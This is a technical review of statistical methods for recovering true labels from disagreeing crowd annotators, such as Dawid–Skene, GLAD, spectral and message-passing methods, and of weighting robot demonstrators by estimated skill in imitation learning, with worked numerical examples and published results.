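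$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{labels})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{labels})}=\beta_i\sum_j s_{ij}\,\alpha_j$$

where s_ij is +1 for a yes and −1 for a no. Easiness multiplies the whole sum, so it can't change which answer wins. It changes how confident the model is. Difficulty can change a label only indirectly, by changing the estimates of the annotators' abilities.

That can be enough, as a simulation by Whitehill and colleagues shows. They generated 1,000 images, half of them hard, and 50 annotators. On hard images, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. Nobody ever got an easy image wrong. GLAD mislabeled 4.5% of the images, Dawid–Skene 8.4% and majority voting 11.2%. (The paper gives a ratio of 25 good annotators to one bad one, but then the majority would practically never be wrong. With two good annotators and 48 bad ones it would be wrong on about 10.5% of the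 images, so the ratio is probably the wrong way round.)

Over all the images, a bad annotator is right 77% of the time, which gives them a weight of 1.21, a third of a good annotator's 3.66. On hard images, the correct weights are 0.16 for a bad annotator and 2.94 for a good one, a ratio of 1 to 18. A model that does not account for difficulty therefore gives bad annotators far too much weight on the hard images, where annotators disagree. GLAD can attribute the perfect scores on easy images to low difficulty, so they barely raise anyone's estimated ability.

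The gain on real photographs was smaller. Whitehill and colleagues had 20 Mechanical Turk annotators judge whether the smiles in 160 photographs were genuine, and compared the results with the labels of two certified experts. GLAD agreed with the experts on 125 photographs and majority voting on 115, compared with 102 for calling every smile fake.

In GLAD, even the hardest item only reduces a competent annotator to guessing. Some items are worse than that and mislead most people. Models from educational testing can represent such items because they subtract difficulty from ability instead of multiplying. In the simplest of them, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

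$$P(y_{ij}=z_i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-b_i)}}$$

where θ_j is now the annotator's ability and b_i the item's difficulty. If b_i is much larger than θ_j, the annotator is nearly always wrong. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, fitted this model and two extensions to six crowd datasets without using the correct answers. On most of the datasets, the estimated abilities and difficulties were close to those they got when they did use the answers. For inferring labels, these models seemed more stable across datasets than most of the alternatives, though not always the best choice.

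Difficulty is hard to estimate because each item needs its own number, and the only direct evidence for it is the few labels the item received. GLAD's scheme would need 6,186 numbers for Phrase Detectives, far more than full matrices do. Paun and colleagues found the data too sparse to fit either of their two models with item difficulty.

People can also be good at different things, and they can differ in how readily they say yes. Welinder, Branson and colleagues, in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (2010), represent each image by a short vector x_i of features that a viewer might notice. Annotator j has a vector of weights w_j for these features and a threshold τ_j, and says yes with probability

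$$P(y_{ij}=1\mid x_i)=\Phi\left(w_j\cdot x_i-\tau_j\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Large weights describe an annotator with a clear view of those features, and a high threshold describes one who is reluctant to say yes. Images near an annotator's dividing line, where w_j · x_i is close to τ_j, are hard for that annotator. With D features, the model needs D + 1 numbers per annotator and D per image, and it infers all of them from the yes/no labels. Later models of robot demonstrators build on this idea of matching a person's skills to the features of a situation.

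In one experiment, Welinder and colleagues had annotators sort invented creatures into two classes that differed in both height and color. They told some annotators to go by height and others to go by color. The model recovered the two groups from the labels alone. It also gave reversed weights to a few annotators who had misread an ambiguous instruction and swapped the classes.

In a second experiment, 40 annotators per image judged whether a photograph showed a duck. Of the 240 photographs, 100 showed ducks, 100 showed geese or grebes, and 40 had no clearly visible bird. Some annotators marked only the ducks, others included grebes, and a third group included both grebes and geese. The new model labeled 75.4% of the photographs correctly, compared with 68.3% for majority voting and 60.4% for GLAD. Always answering "no duck" would have scored 58.3%, almost as high as GLAD. GLAD estimates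 each annotator's ability but not their tendency to say yes. Welinder and colleagues also found in simulations that GLAD does worse than majority voting when annotators' thresholds vary a lot. Their model did well here, but it had 40 labels per photograph, several times what most projects collect.

### Using the items themselves

None of these models looks at the items. A comment full of slurs and a comment about gardening start with the same probability of being abusive, namely the class frequency. In 2010, Vikas Raykar and colleagues replaced that frequency with a classifier. For two classes they used logistic regression on the item's measured features f_i, with a vector of coefficients v:

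$$P(z_i=1\mid f_i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v\cdot f_i}}$$

EM then fits the classifier and the annotators' matrices together. The E-step multiplies the classifier's odds by the odds from the votes. If the classifier gives an 80% chance of yes, the odds are 4 to 1. A single no from an annotator who is right 75% of the time multiplies those odds by 1/3, which gives 4 to 3, or a 57% chance of yes. The M-step recomputes the matrices as before and retrains the classifier on the new probabilities.

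The classifier also makes it possible to compare annotators who never labeled the same item. If one person labels 500 comments and another labels 500 different ones, Dawid–Skene has no disagreements to learn from. But a classifier trained on all 1,000 comments may find a pattern that fits the first person's labels well and the second person's poorly, and the model then gives the second person a lower estimated accuracy. This works only if the features predict the class. Paun and colleagues warn that poorly chosen features do more harm than good because they bias the other estimates too.

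Newer methods use neural networks in the same way. The network predicts the true class, the annotator's matrix converts this into a prediction of the label that annotator will give, and training adjusts both to fit the raw labels. Wullschleger and colleagues found that such methods can beat a classifier trained on majority labels on the *F1 score*, which is high only if a classifier finds most members of a class and raises few false alarms. None of the methods significantly improved both F1 and calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right.

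### How much accuracy do the models add?

Paun and colleagues compared six models with majority voting on four datasets that have expert labels. Their team included Dirk Hovy, who designed MACE, and Bob Carpenter, who had proposed several of the others, so the comparison had no single favorite to promote. Two of the datasets showed clear differences, Snow and colleagues' sentence pairs and Phrase Detectives:

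| Method | Sentence pairs | Phrase Detectives |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90% | 88% |
| One matrix for everyone | 89% | 87% |
| Item difficulty, no annotators | 89% | – |
| Dawid–Skene | 92% | 94% |
| MACE | 93% | 93% |
| Hierarchical Dawid–Skene | 93% | 89% |
| Hierarchical, with item difficulty | 93% | – |

Every method that distinguishes between annotators beats majority vote, and the other methods do slightly worse than majority vote. The gain is two or three points on the sentence pairs, or about 20 of 800 items, and up to six points on Phrase Detectives. Adding item difficulty to a model that already distinguished between annotators didn't raise accuracy. Swapping a model's classes leaves its fit unchanged, so Paun and colleagues gave the models a little help, using about five expert-labeled items per class to match the classes to their names.

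Zheng, Li and colleagues, in *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (2017), ran a larger test, with 17 methods and five datasets. Four of the datasets ask for a choice among fixed answers:

| Task | Labels per item | Majority vote | One-coin | GLAD | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two products the same? | 3 | 89.7% | 92.8% | 92.2% | 93.7% |
| Is a tweet positive about a company? | 20 | 93.3% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 96.0% |
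| How relevant is a document to a topic? | 4.9 | 54.2% | 48.2% | 53.6% | 61.3% |
| What age rating suits a website? | 8.4 | 36.0% | 35.3% | 36.5% | 36.1% |

Dawid–Skene beats majority voting by about three to seven points on the first three tasks. The full confusion matrix helps most on the product task, where annotators are very accurate on different products and much less accurate on identical ones, because one visible difference proves that two products differ, but confirming that they are the same requires checking everything. A single accuracy for each annotator can't represent this gap. About 87% of the pairs are different, so plain accuracy hides much of the effect. The F1 score for finding identical pairs was 59% with majority voting, 64% with the one-coin model and 72% with Dawid–Skene.

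On the relevance task, the one-coin model was 48.2% accurate, six points below majority voting, and its accuracy fell as the number of labels per item rose beyond four. The poor result was partly due to EM's starting values. When Zheng and colleagues set the annotators' initial accuracies from a simulated test of 20 items with known answers, the model's accuracy rose to 55.2%. Dawid–Skene gained only 0.1 points from the same test.

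The website results are poor evidence about any of the methods, because all of them score about 36% while the average annotator's accuracy is 65%. That average weights annotators equally, however many labels they gave, but it seems doubtful that this explains a gap of almost 30 points.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best, but that Dawid–Skene and two similar models that add priors generally do better than the rest on these tasks. One of these is Raykar's 2010 model without the item features, so the comparison doesn't test its classifier. Models with item difficulty, hidden topics or several skills per annotator brought no significant gain and often took much longer to run. On the relevance task, Dawid–Skene took 11 seconds and GLAD took more than an hour and a half.

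The priors made almost no difference to the labels either. On the relevance task, Raykar's version reached 61.6%, against 61.3% for plain Dawid–Skene. Pooling does help a model predict labels it hasn't seen. Paun and colleagues held back a fifth of each annotator's labels at a time and measured the logarithm of the probability that each model gave them, where higher is better. On the "president" sentences, the average per sentence was −1.19 for Dawid–Skene, −0.75 for one shared matrix and −0.63 for the hierarchical model, although all three had labeled 99% of the sentences correctly. Half of the annotators had labeled 20 sentences or fewer, and Dawid–Skene had fitted their individual matrices too closely to those few labels.

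The models can also be much better than majority vote at rating annotators. For 19 established Phrase Detectives players, the correlation between estimated and actual accuracy was 0.65 when accuracy was estimated from agreement with the majority, and 0.99 when it was estimated with Dawid–Skene. A model is therefore more useful for deciding whom to rehire than you would expect from the label accuracies alone.

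### When the majority is enough

Paun and colleagues found no real gain from any model on Snow and colleagues' other two tasks. Majority voting was already right 99% of the time on the "president" sentences and 94% of the time on the task about the order of events.

When annotators are similarly reliable, modeling their reliability doesn't improve on majority vote. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) studies when the majority label is guaranteed to match the best possible one, and small cases are easy to check by hand.

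If five annotators have accuracies between 75% and 80%, and both answers are equally common, each vote weighs between 1.10 and 1.39. Any three of them together weigh at least 3.30 and any two at most 2.77, so the majority always wins the weighted vote too, and knowing the exact accuracies would not change any label. If two of the five were right 95% of the time, their combined weight of 5.89 could overrule three annotators at 75%. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* treats more complex methods as unnecessary for configurations in which majority and weighted voting always agree.

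More labels per item also make majority voting more accurate, up to a point. On the tweets, its accuracy rose by around 20 points over the first ten labels and hardly at all over the next ten. The average annotator was right 79% of the time. If that held for every tweet and the annotators erred independently, a majority vote of 20 would be right more than 99% of the time, but it reached only 93.3%. Many annotators must get some of the same tweets wrong, and collecting more labels doesn't correct those errors.

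Weighting annotators can also make estimates less accurate. In Zheng and colleagues' fifth dataset, annotators rated the emotion in 700 texts on a scale from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. The unweighted mean had an average error of 12.0 points, while three methods that weight the annotators had average errors of 12.2, 13.9 and 16.4.

Dawid–Skene's largest recent losses to majority voting come from crowds of AI systems. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) combined the answers of AI agents on four benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, majority voting was right 62.4% of the time and Dawid–Skene 50.0%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the figures were 65.0% and 55.1%. On the other two benchmarks, the methods were less than a point apart. The paper proposes a competing method that corrects for agents making the same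 mistakes, and it reached about 71% on MMLU without any known answers. Shared mistakes are also a likely reason for Dawid–Skene's losses. If several agents give the same wrong answers, Dawid–Skene treats their agreement as independent confirmation and raises their weight, while a majority vote still counts each agent once.

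## When can reliability be recovered from disagreement alone?

For yes/no questions, one can work out by hand how much the agreement between annotators reveals about their accuracy and what it leaves open.

Code yes as +1 and no as −1, and suppose annotator j has the same accuracy p_j for both classes, as in the one-coin model. Each label is then the truth multiplied by an error term, which is +1 if the annotator is right and −1 if not. If we multiply two annotators' labels for the same item, the truth appears twice and cancels, since (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. Only the two error terms remain. An error term averages p_j − (1 − p_j) = 2p_j − 1, so if the annotators err independently, the average product over many items is

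$$E[y_{i1}\,y_{i2}]=(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)$$

Computing the left-hand side requires no answer key. The product is +1 when the two annotators agree and −1 when they disagree, so an agreement rate of a gives an average of 2a − 1. It doesn't matter how common each class is.

We write θ_j for 2p_j − 1. This is the θ of the MACE model, except that it can be negative, down to −1 for an annotator who is always wrong.

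Annotators A, B and C from the earlier sections agree on 58% (A and B), 58% (A and C) and 52% (B and C) of the items. This gives three equations:

$$\theta_A\theta_B=0.16,\qquad \theta_A\theta_C=0.16,\qquad \theta_B\theta_C=0.04$$

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives θ_A² = 0.64, so θ_A is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. For the other two annotators, θ is 0.2, so each is right 60% of the time. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) extends this calculation to larger crowds. For each annotator, its algorithm picks the two others whose labels are most strongly correlated with each other and repeats the calculation with those three.

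Two annotators' agreement rate is not enough to determine their accuracies, because it gives one equation for two unknowns. If A and B agree 58% of the time, they could be right 90% and 60% of the time, or 70% each, or 100% and 58%. Adding a third annotator who guesses at random doesn't help, since we learn only that this person is guessing from the two new equations. With three informative annotators, the equations determine the accuracies, but there is no extra equation to check the assumption that errors are independent. Four annotators give six agreement rates for four accuracies, so some violations of that assumption would show up as a poor fit.

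### Two solutions that fit equally well

The equation θ_A² = 0.64 has a second solution, θ_A = −0.8. This makes θ_B and θ_C both −0.2, and the three accuracies 10%, 40% and 40%. The product of any two θs stays the same, so the agreement rates do too. Adding items or annotators doesn't remove this sign ambiguity. Models of demonstrators and learned rewards can have the same ambiguity.

Choosing between the two possible solutions requires information from outside the labels. Bonald and Combes assume that the θs add up to more than zero, which means average accuracy is above 50%. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, apply the same rule after running EM. If the average estimated accuracy is 50% or less, they reverse all the labels and accuracies.

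One could also assume that most annotators beat chance, but this can lead to the opposite conclusion from assuming that their average accuracy is above 50%. Suppose A agrees with B and with C on only 42% of the items, while B and C still agree on 52%. The accuracies of A, B and C are then either 90%, 40% and 40%, or 10%, 60% and 60%, and we can't tell which from the labels. Assuming that the average is above 50% selects the first solution, while assuming that most annotators beat chance selects the second.

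*Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) offers another justification for assuming that the average annotator beats chance, which is to define the truth as whatever most of the crowd would say if everyone answered every question. The assumption then holds almost by definition, but the model estimates a consensus, which may not be what the person buying the labels wanted.

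Gold items, whose correct labels are known in advance, offer a more direct way to choose between the solutions. In the original example, suppose A, B and C answer one gold item and we choose whichever solution makes their answers more probable. This picks the right solution whenever A answers correctly, which is 90% of the time. With three gold items, the chance rises to 97%. Choosing a solution therefore takes far fewer gold items than measuring a single annotator's accuracy to within eight points, which took 100 in the first section. If the crowd splits into groups that never label the same items, each group needs its own gold items.

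### How many items it takes

The triangle formula divides by the agreement between the other two annotators, so when they are weak, small changes in their agreement can shift the estimate a lot. If B and C happened to agree on 54% of a sample instead of 52%, A's estimated accuracy would fall from 90% to 78%. At 51%, θ_A² would be 1.28, which is impossible. With 1,000 items, random variation of this size is common.

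To estimate A's accuracy with a standard error of two percentage points, we would need about 60,000 items labeled by all three annotators. If B and C were also right 90% of the time, we would need only about 320, compared with 225 if we had an answer key. The number of items needed therefore depends heavily on how accurate B and C are.

Bonald and Combes prove that no method can avoid this problem. In the worst case, the number of items needed to estimate every θ to within ε grows as

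$$\frac{1}{\alpha^2\,a^4\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Here α is the probability that an annotator labels a given item. To define a, take each annotator's most informative pair of colleagues and measure how informative that pair is; a is the lowest of these values. For A, B and C, a is 0.2, and for three annotators with 90% accuracy it is 0.8. Because a is raised to the fourth power, halving it requires 16 times as many items. Their algorithm comes within a constant and a logarithmic factor of this limit.

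The α² appears because we can measure two annotators' agreement only on items they both labeled. If everyone labels a random 10% of the items, any two people share only 1% of them. Under single labeling, where each item gets one label, they share none, and we can't estimate anyone's reliability from the labels alone. The triangle formula needs only two labels per item, because the items A and B share can differ from the items A and C share.

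The sign can also be hard to determine. In Bonald and Combes's worst case, two annotators tend to be right, two others are wrong just as often, and everyone else is barely better than a coin toss. Swapping the two pairs would not change how often these four annotators agree with one another. The only evidence of which pair tends to be right is that the remaining annotators agree with it slightly more often, and detecting that difference takes many items.

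### More than two classes

A full confusion matrix has more unknowns, and pairwise agreement no longer determines them. Three annotators answering yes/no questions can produce eight patterns of labels, and because the probabilities of these patterns sum to one, only seven are free. The Dawid–Skene model also has seven unknowns, two for each annotator and one for the class frequency, so determining them requires all seven probabilities. Two annotators would give only three free probabilities, which is too few to determine the model's five unknowns.

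*Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) uses triples to find a starting point for EM. The method divides the annotators at random into three groups and averages the labels within each group, so that each group acts like one annotator. It then tabulates how often each combination of labels from the three groups occurs. Under conditional independence, this table is a sum of K simpler tables, one for each true class. A calculation related to finding the eigenvectors of a matrix separates them and gives an average confusion matrix for each group, which is why such methods are called *spectral*. Comparing one person's labels with those of another group gives that person's own matrix.

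The decomposition recovers the classes without identifying their labels. This is the multi-class version of the sign ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues match each class to the label the group gives it most often. This requires that, on average within each group, the correct label be more likely than any particular wrong one, though individual annotators can still be adversarial. The method also requires that every class and every annotator appear in the data, and that the groups' matrices be invertible, so that no class's label probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'.

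Under these conditions, the estimates get arbitrarily close to the true matrices, given enough items. The number of items the proof requires can be enormous, because it grows with the 13th power of 1/σ, where σ measures how well the groups tell the classes apart. Halving σ multiplies the number by 8,192. Zhang and colleagues say this requirement might be improved. Their requirement for the one-coin model is much milder and depends heavily on the third most informative annotator, as one would expect from the triangle.

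EM then refines the estimates. If the starting matrices are close enough to the truth and there are enough annotators and items, a single round of EM labels every item correctly with high probability. The proof also assumes that no entry in any annotator's matrix is zero, which excludes perfect annotators. In *Fast Dawid-Skene*, Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018) prove a weaker guarantee for a faster variant that assigns each item a single label in each round. If this variant starts near a local maximum of the likelihood, it converges to that maximum, which may not be the global one.

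The number of annotators needed depends on how much evidence each one supplies. On evenly split yes/no questions, an annotator who is right 90% of the time adds 2.20 to the correct side of the weighted vote when right and subtracts 2.20 when wrong. The average contribution is 1.76, compared with only 0.08 for an annotator who is right 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee requires the sum of these averages across an item's annotators to exceed roughly the logarithm of the number of items. They also show that if the sum is below 0.25, as it is for three annotators at 60% (0.24), every method gets a constant share of the items wrong in the worst case.

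On real data, the spectral start made little difference. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the usual start from majority votes on five datasets. The table shows the share of items that each method got wrong:

| Task | Majority vote | EM from majority vote | EM from spectral start | Message passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 24.1% | 11.1% | 10.1% | 11.1% |
| Sentence pairs | 10.3% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 39.8% |
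| Document quality | 34.9% | 30.0% | 29.8% | 52.0% |
| Dog breeds | 19.6% | 16.7% | 16.9% | 31.7% |
| Web search relevance | 26.9% | 15.7% | 15.9% | 42.9% |

The two versions of EM never differ by more than about one point. The spectral method mainly adds a proof that EM can work under stated conditions. In practice, the majority vote seems to be a good enough starting point for EM.

### How many labels to buy

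The last column of the table shows a version of Karger and colleagues' method for yes/no questions. They ask how many labels per item one has to pay for. They assume that annotators come and go, so nobody can find the good ones and rehire them, and that each annotator is equally accurate on all items.

The method passes two kinds of numbers, called messages, between items and annotators:

$$x_{i\to j}=\sum_{j'\neq j} y_{ij'}\,w_{j'\to i},\qquad w_{j\to i}=\sum_{i'\neq i} y_{i'j}\,x_{i'\to j}$$

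The method alternates between two steps. The first takes a weighted vote on item i, leaving out annotator j. The second measures how well j's labels on the other items match the votes on those items, and the result becomes j's weight in the next vote on item i. Leaving out j's label prevents annotators from confirming themselves. The weights start as random numbers averaging 1, which builds in the assumption that the typical annotator beats chance. After some rounds, the sign of the weighted vote gives each item's label.

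The necessary budget depends on the crowd's *collective quality* q, the average of (2p − 1)². If a third of the crowd is like A and the rest are like B and C, q is 0.24. If some annotators are perfect and the rest toss coins, q is the share of perfect ones. Karger and colleagues prove that an error rate of ε takes on the order of

$$\frac{1}{q}\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

labels per item, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Majority voting can need 1/q² instead of 1/q. When the crowd's quality halves, the budget doubles with the better method and quadruples with majority voting.

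Suppose one annotator in ten is perfect, the others toss coins, and each item gets 100 labels. About ten of an item's labels are then informed, but the coin tosses typically favor one side by nine or ten votes, so majority voting is wrong about 16% of the time. Someone who knew which annotators were perfect would fail only on items that none of them had labeled, and almost every item has a label from at least one of them. Gao and Zhou prove that if the number of perfect annotators grows more slowly than the square root of the total number of annotators, the accuracy of majority voting approaches that of a coin toss.

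The formula shows how the required number of labels scales, but it's a poor guide to how many to order. For q = 0.24 and a 5% error rate, the proofs show that about 5 labels per item are necessary in the worst case and 492 are sufficient.

The number of labels per annotator matters too, because a person who labels one item reveals nothing about their reliability. If each item gets ℓ labels and each annotator labels r items, the guarantee requires

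$$(\ell-1)(r-1)\,q^2>1.$$

Below this threshold, Karger and colleagues found that more rounds made the results worse and majority voting did better. They tested the prediction on 28 Mechanical Turk workers who compared colors in 50 questions. The crowd's quality q was about 0.175, which puts the threshold at about five labels per question. Their method overtook majority voting at around eight labels. Roughly 1 + 1/q items per annotator, or seven in this crowd, are enough for the 1/q budget, and longer batches help only a little.

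All of this assumes that there are very many items, assigned to annotators at random and in equal numbers. Real crowds rarely work like this, since people on Mechanical Turk can usually stop when they like. Zhang and colleagues suspect that such idealized assumptions explain the poor results in the table. The bird data support this explanation, since all 39 annotators labeled all 108 images and message passing did as well as EM.

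Karger and colleagues prove that if good annotators can't be rehired, choosing which items need more labels as the answers come in can't improve the 1/q scaling of cost in the worst case. They conclude that a reliable reputation system would be worth more.

Once a model is fitted, item features can further reduce the number of labels needed. Liu and Wang (2019), in *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing*, train a classifier to imitate each annotator and collect real labels mainly for new items where the classifiers' predictions are uncertain. On several datasets, they needed 0.1 labels per new item to come close to the accuracy of asking every annotator. This is consistent with the budget theorems, which assume that nothing is known about an item except its labels.

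### Why rough estimates can give accurate labels

The label from a weighted vote depends only on whether the total is above or below zero, so errors in the weights don't always change it. In the A, B and C example, the best rule always follows A, because A's weight of 2.20 exceeds the other two combined. If we wrongly estimated A's accuracy at 80% and the other two at 65% each, A's weight would be 1.39 and the others would total 1.24, so every label would stay the same. The confidence would be less accurate, though. When B and C both disagree with A, A is right 80% of the time, but these estimates imply 54%.

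In larger crowds, a mistaken weight can change a label only if the vote is close. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, give a bound that makes this concrete. If every annotator labels every yes/no item and annotator j has weight v_j, the expected share of wrong labels is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{2}\right),\qquad t=\frac{\sum_j v_j\,(2p_j-1)}{\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}}$$

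provided that t is positive. The bound is lowest when each weight is proportional to 2p_j − 1. Take ten annotators like A and twenty like B. With the best weights, at most 2.7% of the labels are wrong. If we again take 90% for 80% and 60% for 65%, the limit rises only to 3.6%. With equal weights it is 9.1%. It seems to matter much more to know roughly who is good than to know exactly how good they are.

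Li and Yu's bound assumes that errors are independent and that the weights are chosen without looking at the labels, so it doesn't directly cover weights that EM has fitted to the same data. Zhang and colleagues' theorem covers EM and requires only a rough starting estimate. How rough the estimate can be depends on the annotators, not on the number of items.

Nearly correct labels then serve as an answer key for the annotators. Zhang and colleagues prove that each row of an annotator's confusion matrix can be estimated almost as precisely as if the true labels were known, with precision depending on how many items of that class the annotator labeled. Gao and Zhou find the same for a single accuracy per annotator when everyone labels every item. Their proof needs more items than the square of the number of annotators, so 100 annotators would require well over 10,000 items.

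These results depend on each annotator's accuracy staying the same across items. Gao and Zhou describe a crowd in which half the annotators are right 80% of the time on common items and guess on rare ones, while the other half do the opposite. Dawid–Skene learns its weights mostly from the common items, so it gives almost no weight to the annotators who are accurate on rare items and labels those items poorly. With enough annotators, majority voting gets both kinds right. If only 100 of 10,000 items are rare, the overall error rate would hardly show the problem.

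Even with a perfect answer key, a few labels give only a rough estimate of an annotator's reliability. With 13 labels, the median per annotator in Phrase Detectives, the estimate for someone who is right 80% of the time has a standard error of 11 percentage points. That may be precise enough for weighting the person's votes, but it's a weak basis for deciding whether to pay or dismiss them.

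## How are robot demonstrators weighted by estimated skill?

Behavior cloning gives every recorded action the same weight, much as majority voting does with labels. To weight demonstrators by skill instead, researchers have reused the crowd models with new names for the parts:

| Labeling | Imitation |
|---|---|
| item | state |
| reported label | recorded action |
| latent label | what the best policy would do in that state |
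| annotator's reliability | demonstrator's expertise |

A demonstrator's *expertise* usually runs from 0, for random actions, to 1, for the best policy. Estimating it requires only a record of who produced which actions, not an answer key. But demonstrations differ from labels in several ways that make expertise harder to estimate.

### What does not carry over from labels

Two operators rarely pass through the same state, so agreement rates can't be calculated. Operators must instead be compared across similar states, which can be done by training one policy on everyone's data and checking how well each operator's actions fit it. Raykar's classifier similarly made it possible to compare annotators who had labeled no items in common.

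The states that demonstrators reach also depend on their skill. An operator who never drops a part never shows how to pick it up again, so much of the data on recovering from mistakes comes from the operators who make them.

A photograph of a duck has one correct label, but a robot can have several equally good actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. The latent truth is therefore a probability for each action, and an expert who alternates between the two sides can look like an indecisive novice.

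Finally, a robot's actions change its later states, whereas a wrong label on one photograph has no effect on the next. A wrong movement can take the robot somewhere no demonstrator has been, where its next movement is more likely to be wrong too. Roboticists call this *compounding error*. Even if mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes, a policy that errs in 1% of its steps would get through 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time.

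*VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019) presents an early model of demonstrator skill designed with compounding error in mind. In this model, every demonstrator intends the best action but executes it with a random error, whose typical size varies by demonstrator. Fitting the model directly amounts to using Raykar's annotator model with continuous actions in place of classes. Tangkaratt and colleagues found that direct fitting handled poor demonstrations fairly well but still suffered from compounding error. Their method instead learns a reward function along with the error sizes, then trains a policy on that reward in a simulator, where the policy can practice in states that nobody demonstrated. On a simulated running robot, it scored 4,559, compared with 1,244 for the best competing method. It also ranked ten simulated demonstrators correctly by skill, though it estimated the error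 sizes of the weakest ones less accurately.

### The ILEED model

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, proposed a model called ILEED that needs no simulator. It allows a person to be good at one part of a task and bad at another. Each state s has a vector f(s) that describes which skills it calls for, and each demonstrator i has a vector ω_i that describes how good they are at each skill. A logistic function turns the product of the two into an expertise between 0 and 1:

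$$\rho_i(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-f(s)\cdot\omega_i}}$$

Suppose the two skills are grasping and placing, and a demonstrator's vector is (1, −1). Their expertise is 0.88 in a state with the vector (2, 0), which calls only for grasping, and 0.12 in a state with the vector (0, 2), which calls only for placing. The model learns the demonstrator and state vectors from the data, so in practice the skills have no names. Beliaev and colleagues got the idea from Welinder and colleagues' model of image annotators.

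If the robot chooses from a fixed set of actions 𝒜, the demonstrator's behavior is a mixture of the best policy π* and random choice:

$$P(a\mid s,i)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

Here |𝒜| is the number of actions. This is close to the MACE model, in which annotators either know the answer or guess, except that all guesses are equally likely and the right answer can be a distribution. If the best policy always takes one particular action, the formula is the one-coin model. (REALM, a later method for language-model training data, reuses this mixture.) Since expertise can't be negative, the model can't represent adversarial demonstrators. It treats someone who always steers the wrong way as unskilled, and can't learn from them by reversing their actions.

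A robot arm's movements are continuous, so the best policy is a mixture of several bell curves, which can represent passing an obstacle on either side. A demonstrator's curves have the same centers, but their variances are divided by the demonstrator's expertise, ρ. At an expertise of 0.25, each variance is four times that of the best policy.

Training looks for the policy, the state vectors and the demonstrator vectors that together make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

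$$\max_{\theta,f,\omega}\;\sum_i\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\log\left[\rho_i(s)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|\mathcal{A}|}\right]$$

D_i is the set of state-action pairs from demonstrator i. If every ρ is 1, this is the behavior cloning formula from the first section. ILEED improves all the quantities together in small steps instead of alternating between them as EM does, but the effect on the policy is similar. Differentiating the logarithm shows that each recorded action pulls the policy toward itself, as in cloning, but with a weight of

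$$w=\frac{\rho_i(s)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\rho_i(s)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)+(1-\rho_i(s))/|\mathcal{A}|}$$

By Bayes' rule, w is the probability that the action came from the best policy rather than from random choice, which is what an E-step would compute. For example, suppose there are four actions, and the current policy gives turning left a probability of 70% and turning right 10%. Turning right gets a weight of 0.78 if the demonstrator's expertise is 0.9, but only 0.09 if it is 0.2. Turning left gets 0.96 from the first demonstrator and 0.41 from the second. So a skilled demonstrator can shift the policy toward actions it currently gives low probability, while an unskilled demonstrator's actions count mostly when the policy already favors them.

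Like EM, this procedure can stop at a poor solution. On a gridworld task with moving obstacles, the policy learned from a single training run beat the average demonstrator in 37% of trials. This rose to 84% when Beliaev and colleagues trained 20 times from different starting points and kept the solution with the highest likelihood.

### A perfect policy or a hesitant one

More than one policy may maximize the likelihood. Suppose that in some state a demonstrator picks one of four actions 62.5% of the time and each of the others 12.5% of the time. If the best policy always picks the most frequent action and the demonstrator's expertise is 0.5, the model predicts these numbers, since 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 and 0.5/4 = 0.125. But the model also predicts them if the best policy itself picks the four actions with these probabilities and the demonstrator follows it perfectly, with an expertise of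 1.

Adding a second demonstrator doesn't settle which policy is correct. Someone with an expertise of 0.25 under the perfect policy would pick the first action 43.75% of the time, the same as someone with an expertise of 0.5 under the hesitant policy. In general, we can make the policy more random and raise everyone's expertise by the same factor without changing the fit, as long as nobody's expertise exceeds 1. Unlike the sign ambiguity, this one never reverses good and bad, so both policies favor the same action.

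The difference still matters when a robot acts on the policy. If a task takes ten correct steps in a row, the hesitant policy succeeds less than 1% of the time. Always taking the most probable action instead can be a mistake when the best policy needs some randomness. In one gridworld task, the trained policy that produced the demonstrations had no memory and sometimes got stuck. Replacing 10% of its actions with random ones raised its average score from 0.87 to 0.90.

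Beliaev and colleagues prove that the best policy is the only solution if the state vectors are known and overlap in the right way. The logistic formula makes the log odds of a demonstrator's expertise proportional to the skills that the state calls for. If one state's vector is the sum of two others, a demonstrator's log odds in that state must be the sum of their log odds in the other two. For example, a demonstrator with an expertise of 0.4 in each of those two states must have an expertise of 0.31 in the third, and one with 0.2 in each must have 0.06.

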